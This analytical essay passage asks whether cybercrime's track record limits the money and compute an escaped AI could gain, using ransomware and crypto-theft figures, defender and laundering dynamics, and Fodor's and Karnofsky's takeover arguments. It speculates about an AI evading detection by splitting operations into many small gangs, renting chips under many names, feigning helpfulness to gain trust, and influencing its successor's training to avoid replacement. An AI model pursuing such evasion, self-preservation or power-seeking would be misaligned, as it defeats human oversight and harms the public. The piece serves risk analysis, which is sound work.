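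For ransomware, payment records are a better guide than complaints. Chainalysis traced about $820 million in ransoms for 2025, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. That is 25 times the loss that victims reported to the FBI. The total will probably grow, since Chainalysis raised its 2024 total from $813 million to $892 million as it linked more payments to gangs. It expects the 2025 figure to reach $900 million, still below the record $1.1 billion for 2023 reported in ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*.

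Cryptocurrency theft brings in more, but much less steadily. Chainalysis counted more than $3.4 billion stolen in 2025, according to The Record's *Over $3.4 billion in crypto stolen throughout 2025*. *Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026* (Francis, 2026) gives $2.51 billion for 2025 and $8.74 billion for 2026 up to early November. The October theft from Binance accounts for that increase, since the 2026 figure would be about $2.4 billion without it.

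None of these sums measures criminals' profit. According to ASIS International, when hackers attacked the casino company MGM Resorts in 2023, MGM paid no ransom but estimated its damage at over $100 million. In other cases, somebody stops the money before it reaches the criminals. Security Point Break (2026) reports that in 2025 the FBI's recovery team froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that criminals tried to take in the 3,900 cases it handled.

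In 2022 a hacker created tokens worth about $570 million on Binance's platform but got away with only about $115 million, according to *World’s biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack* (Matthews, 2026). Estimates of how much was frozen after the 2026 theft from Binance range from the $2.7 billion mentioned earlier to the roughly $3 billion that its chief executive gave in Slashdot's *Binance Suffers Biggest Crypto Hack In History With $6.3 Billion Affected* (2026).

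| Case | Loss, or sum at stake | Most that the criminals could keep |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the FBI's recovery team handled, 2025 | $1.16 billion | $481 million |
| MGM Resorts, 2023 | Over $100 million | No ransom |
| Binance, 2022 | $570 million | $115 million |
| Binance, 2026 | $6.3 billion | $3.3 to $3.6 billion |

The last column still shows revenue. Affiliates, money mules and launderers take their shares before anyone can reinvest the rest.

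### What the known failures leave out

According to the upper-bound argument, an AI would get roughly as far as able criminals have. This assumes that the known cases are a fair sample of what people could achieve, and there are good reasons to doubt that.

The Consumer Federation of America estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, over seven times what victims reported to the FBI, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). But the upper bound on a criminal enterprise's size depends on the most successful criminals, and many small unreported frauds don't make any one gang larger.

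A rough calculation suggests that the largest criminal gang could take several times as much as the largest one we know of. We assume that we know of one gang in seven, and that a gang's size doesn't affect whether we know of it. Criminal takings are very unequal, so we also assume that the number of gangs taking more than x is proportional to 1/x^α. The largest of N gangs then typically takes an amount proportional to N^(1/α). The largest gang would therefore take about seven times as much as the largest known one if α = 1, and about 2.6 times as much if α = 2.

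That would raise the upper bound without removing it. A gang's chance of staying hidden probably does depend on its size, though. Large gangs attract more investigators but can also afford better concealment, and a thief who moved early into legal business may not appear in any police file. Political power is much harder to hide. If a hacker ran a country, everyone would know who ran it, even if nobody knew how the hacker first got rich. So the possibility of undetected crime weakens an upper bound on the money criminals can gain more than it weakens one on their political power.

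Crimes by AIs could also go unrecognized. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky points out that many customers use AI models under agreements to delete every conversation. If an AI did damage with a customer's login, investigators might find only the customer's name. He thinks there could be an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl without anyone recognizing that AI caused it.

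The sample also leaves out most of the people who would be best at cybercrime, because they have good jobs. Suppose cybercrime brings in $300,000 a year and the risk of prison offsets $100,000 of that. The remaining $200,000 would tempt a programmer who earns $20,000 but not one who earns $400,000. An escaped AI with the second programmer's skills might have no salary to give up, so it could commit crimes that people of similar ability have left alone.

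North Korea picks talented students and trains them as hackers. Its hackers took about 59 percent of the cryptocurrency stolen in 2025, according to *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again* (Garcia, 2025). State protection surely helped too, but the share suggests that private gangs have been short of talent. But some criminals are highly skilled. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) mentions groups made up of government hackers working on the side. Lack of ability therefore can't be the whole reason that nobody has gone from cybercrime to dominance.

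### A nuisance and a threat

Governments have mostly policed cybercrime as an expensive nuisance. Reported losses of $20.9 billion equal about 0.07 percent of annual US economic output. The FBI received more than a million complaints in 2025, and its recovery team handled 3,900 cases, less than 0.4 percent of that total. Those cases were large, averaging almost $300,000, and the team froze 58 percent of the money.

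Cybercriminals have therefore seldom faced a government that was seriously trying to destroy them, and we can't learn from their record how such a fight would go. But governments have held back more strength than criminals have. Lohn notes that national governments have the authority and capacity to break into rivals' networks and disrupt attacks before they happen. An AI that grew into a threat to the state would face a response that no ransomware gang has had to survive. This supports the upper-bound argument's conclusion, although the evidence is governments' capabilities rather than criminals' failures.

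The government would first have to recognize the threat. If an AI ran 100 separate operations that each took $10 million a year, they might look like 100 ordinary gangs, none of which would prompt a military response. The AI could not hide this way for long if it spent the combined $1 billion on something conspicuous.

### Honest income

The amount criminals take also doesn't limit what an AI could earn by working. Suppose a copy can do freelance work around the clock for $20 an hour and costs $0.60 an hour to run, as in the cheapest case of the earlier server example. It would make a profit of about $170,000 a year, so about 4,800 copies could together make as much as all the ransoms Chainalysis traced for 2025.

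But the AI would have to compete with AI companies, which sell the same kind of labor to anyone with a credit card, and competition should push the price down toward the cost of computing. If the price fell to $1 an hour, each copy would make about $3,500 a year, and the AI would need 234,000 copies to match the same ransoms. Honest work would pay well only if the AI could do something that other sellers can't, or if customers were slow to notice cheaper sellers.

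Human fronts could help with the first of these. Cold Takes suggests that AIs could give their human allies valuable inventions or instructions for making money. A valuable invention is worth more than an hour of routine programming, and selling it legally doesn't attract police attention. How much an AI could make this way depends on how good its ideas are, which we can't learn from the history of ransomware.

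### More attacks for the same money

Anyone making the lower-bound argument has to explain why ransomware revenue has stopped growing. Gangs claimed 50 percent more attacks in 2025 than in 2024. Even if 2025 revenue reaches the expected $900 million, it will be only 0.9 percent higher than in 2024, and revenue per claimed attack will be about a third lower.

If 50 percent more attacks always raised revenue by 0.9 percent, ten times as many attacks would raise it by only about 5 percent. An AI that multiplied the number of attacks would then mostly take revenue from other gangs. One year of data isn't enough to establish that rule, since much of the change came from victims refusing to pay. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports that 78.9 percent of victims paid in 2022, 63.8 percent in 2024 and 28 percent in 2025. Companies may have had better backups or trusted gangs less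 to keep their promises.

The median ransom payment rose from $12,738 to $59,556, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*. By these figures, the number of paying victims fell by about a third, so the average payment must have risen by roughly half, while the median nearly quintupled. Many small payments seem to have disappeared, and the largest ransoms seem to have grown much less than the median. The estimate is rough because it combines attacks that gangs claimed with payments that analysts traced.

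Thieves run out of victims sooner when their thefts are very large. After Binance, a thief who wants to take more than $6.3 billion in one break-in has few places left to try. A theft of that size also reduces the value of the stolen coins. Matthews reports that cryptocurrency prices plunged as Binance suspended withdrawals. Stealing $1 million of coins has no effect on the price, but a 10 percent fall would cost a thief holding $3.3 billion in coins $330 million.

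The extra victims whom cheap AI labor would make worth attacking, by Herley's rule, are mostly people and firms with less money.

### Defenders with the same tools

Human cybercriminals took money from victims whose defenses were largely human, whereas a resource-seeking AI would face defenders who also use AI. Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favors the attacker and nine that it favors the defender, asked how better AI would affect each, and found no single answer.

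An attacker can choose its target and needs only one success, but it has to get through every layer of defense. Suppose an intruder must pass five safeguards and has a 50 percent chance of passing each one, so that about 3 percent of its attempts succeed. If defenders use AI to cut its chance at each safeguard to 30 percent, about 0.24 percent succeed, or one-thirteenth as many. If the intruder instead uses AI to raise that chance to 70 percent, about 17 percent succeed, more than five times the original rate. Modest improvements at each safeguard multiply, so a great deal depends on which side improves first.

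Lohn also notes that defenders outnumber attackers. Developers who fix a flaw protect everyone who installs the fix, and defenders can observe their own networks. Small organizations are the most vulnerable because they can't afford large security teams or the most talented people. Cheap AI labor would help an attacker reach them, but it could also give them round-the-clock monitoring that they could never afford to hire people for.

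The success of past gangs is therefore only weak evidence that an AI starting later could do at least as well. Most of the software flaws they profited from have been patched, and their victims have hired better defenders or learned not to pay. Conti's methods would presumably bring in less today, even if an AI carried them out perfectly.

### Partners and experience

The totals also come from many groups that spent decades learning to divide the work. Laundering alone is now a large trade. Chainalysis' *2026 Crypto Crime Report Introduction* (2026) describes specialized networks that sell it as a service to other criminals. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026), criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, and Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of it.

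Those networks used nearly 1,800 active wallets, which handled an average of about $9 million each. At that rate, an AI with $1 billion to launder would need the yearly capacity of about 110 wallets, and would have to pay the people behind them and trust them not to keep the money. Only a handful of such wallets had existed a few years earlier. Laundering capacity can evidently grow quickly to meet demand, so cash-out is less of a fixed limit than it seemed when Herley wrote about money mules.

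An AI may have read thousands of forum posts and court files in training, so it wouldn't need decades to learn what is already in writing. It would still have to find out which launderers are currently trustworthy, what they charge, and which of them work for the police. Existing gangs learned this through years of mistakes, and they have no reason to publish it.

### What a billion dollars buys

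Suppose an AI does end up with $1 billion that it can spend. At $2 an hour per chip, which is now on the low side for modern data-center chips, it could rent about 57,000 chips for a year. At the $3 assumed in the earlier server example, it could rent about 38,000, and at $6 about 19,000. These prices are illustrative, since real ones depend on the chip and the length of the contract.

| Sum | Chips for a year at $2 an hour | At $3 | At $6 |
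|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million, about a year's revenue for a very successful ransomware group | 5,700 | 3,800 | 1,900 |
| $820 million, all the ransoms traced for 2025 | 47,000 | 31,000 | 16,000 |
| $1 billion | 57,000 | 38,000 | 19,000 |
| $3.3 billion, a high estimate of what the Binance thieves kept | 188,000 | 126,000 | 63,000 |

If eight chips can run 40 copies, as in the earlier example, 38,000 chips can run about 190,000. That is more than 2,000 copies for every person on Conti's payroll of 81. Karnofsky's main scenario has about 1,600 times as many copies, 300 million, and they start out on a company's own hardware.

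Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta were each on course to spend more than $100 billion in 2026 on data centers and other equipment. At that rate, each would spend $1 billion in less than four days. Not all of this money goes to AI. But much of what the companies buy will last for years, whereas the AI's rental runs out after twelve months. Unless its copies have earned at least another $1 billion by then, the AI will have to shut some of them down.

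The AI also could not easily rent 38,000 chips without attracting attention. With cooling, they might draw about 57 megawatts, roughly as much as 47,000 American homes. A hosting company would want to know who was ordering them. The AI could spread its order over hundreds of companies under different names, but each name would add an account that somebody might investigate.

A billion dollars is still a lot of money for an actor that began with almost nothing. It would pay for years of quiet research with a few thousand copies, or for lawyers, offices and a large human staff. But crime on the scale seen so far would raise far too little money to compete with the leading AI companies in computing power.

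### Frozen money and slow factories

James Fodor, a critic of AI takeover scenarios, doubts that an AI could turn money into control. He argues that governments could freeze its assets and block its transfers, and could blockade and sanction any territory it held. He points out that Vladimir Putin, who has far more power than an AI could easily acquire, still has great difficulty imposing his will on neighboring countries.

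*How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) reports that within a day of the Binance theft, $2.84 billion, or about 44 percent of the stolen money, was frozen, while $3.33 billion was in assets that nobody can freeze. Freezing can therefore take a large part of a thief's money, but not all of it, and an AI that planned ahead could lose less by avoiding coins that have an issuer.

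Fodor's objection becomes stronger once the AI spends the money. Even if nobody can freeze its cryptocurrency, a hosting company can cancel a contract, customs officers can hold a shipment, and police can seal a factory. The AI needs to keep what it buys for years, and larger purchases are easier to find.

Fodor also argues that weapons and advanced technology take years to develop, however clever the designer. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years from first design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. Such projects need precise machinery, particular materials, repeated tests, and know-how that comes only from doing the work. Even large thefts would buy little equipment of this kind. The Ford cost about $13 billion, slightly more than North Korea's hackers have stolen since 2017.

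One reply is that AIs could think and communicate much faster than people, so ideas that took human researchers decades to develop might take them far less time. This is persuasive for software and mathematics, but faster thinking doesn't shorten an engine test, and somebody has to build the engine first. Fodor's examples may overstate the delay, though, because an AI that wanted to weaken governments wouldn't have to build fighters or carriers. It might achieve more by disabling other people's equipment.

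### Would a modest base be enough?

Karnofsky's 2022 essay on Cold Takes gives several reasons to think that AIs could manage without an army at first. A great many AIs could run in a fairly small space, possibly underground, or across several sites. They could earn money and use it to expand. They could also work with people, some of them unwitting, to manufacture robots with hidden controls. Once the AIs had enough weapons and human allies, governments might hesitate to attack them, as they do with many small countries. The AIs would seem to be gathering resources and behaving badly, but the extent of the danger might stay unclear until it was too late.

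The comparison with small countries leaves out the hardest step, which is getting from a warehouse full of servers to something like a country while the AI's assets are still easy to seize. Attacking a small country is a war because it has borders, soldiers and a seat at the United Nations, whereas police need only a warrant to seize servers in a warehouse outside Frankfurt. Fodor's objection is about the period when the AI is still that vulnerable.

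Karnofsky's main scenario avoids part of this problem by assuming that companies have already deployed huge numbers of AIs, including in robots and military equipment, and that these AIs coordinate with the ones at the base. If people tried to fight back, much of their own equipment would no longer work for them. The argument depends far more on this assumption than on the money. A lone AI that had escaped with $1 billion would have no such allies unless it could win them over.

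In the 2025 interview, Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that many of the obstacles to a takeover might lie in getting AIs at different companies to work together. By then he worked at Anthropic, which his wife had helped to found, so he had a financial interest in the industry. He thought people would be in serious trouble if almost all AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons, and especially if the AIs were far more capable than humans. But he thought people might be able to make a takeover very hard, or practically impossible, while AIs were still at roughly human level. They could use that period to get AIs' help in making later ones safer.

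He thinks the best strategy for an AI that wants power might be to do nothing wrong. It would be helpful and honest, and people would put it in charge of more and more. The main difficulty he sees with waiting is that a newer model with different goals may replace the AI first. An AI with that deadline might try to influence how its developer trains the next model, or look for a safe place from which to make deals with other AIs.

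On this view, stealing a fortune is usually a poor choice. Karnofsky says releasing a biological weapon would be one of an AI's worst options, because it would make everyone angry and alert without giving the AI control. A theft of several billion dollars would do less harm, but it would have some of the same drawbacks if people traced it to an AI. Karnofsky also doubts that cyberattacks are among the greatest dangers from AI, because they have rarely caused enormous damage. He expects AI to gradually increase losses from crimes such as business email compromise by making criminals more productive. The Binance theft came fifteen months later and was about four times as large as the previous record, so the growth may be less gradual than he expected.

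He also expects that AIs at responsible companies could help detect and stop rogue ones, and notes that the side with 90 percent of the resources has usually won. An AI that had stolen $1 billion would have less than 0.25 percent of what the four technology companies were spending in 2026. It would have to make up the difference by recruiting some of the AIs those companies run.

Waiting works only for an AI that people still trust. An AI that has already escaped has no job where it can earn more responsibility, and it must keep paying for servers. It may have to steal or find paid work to keep running, even if a more patient AI would do neither.
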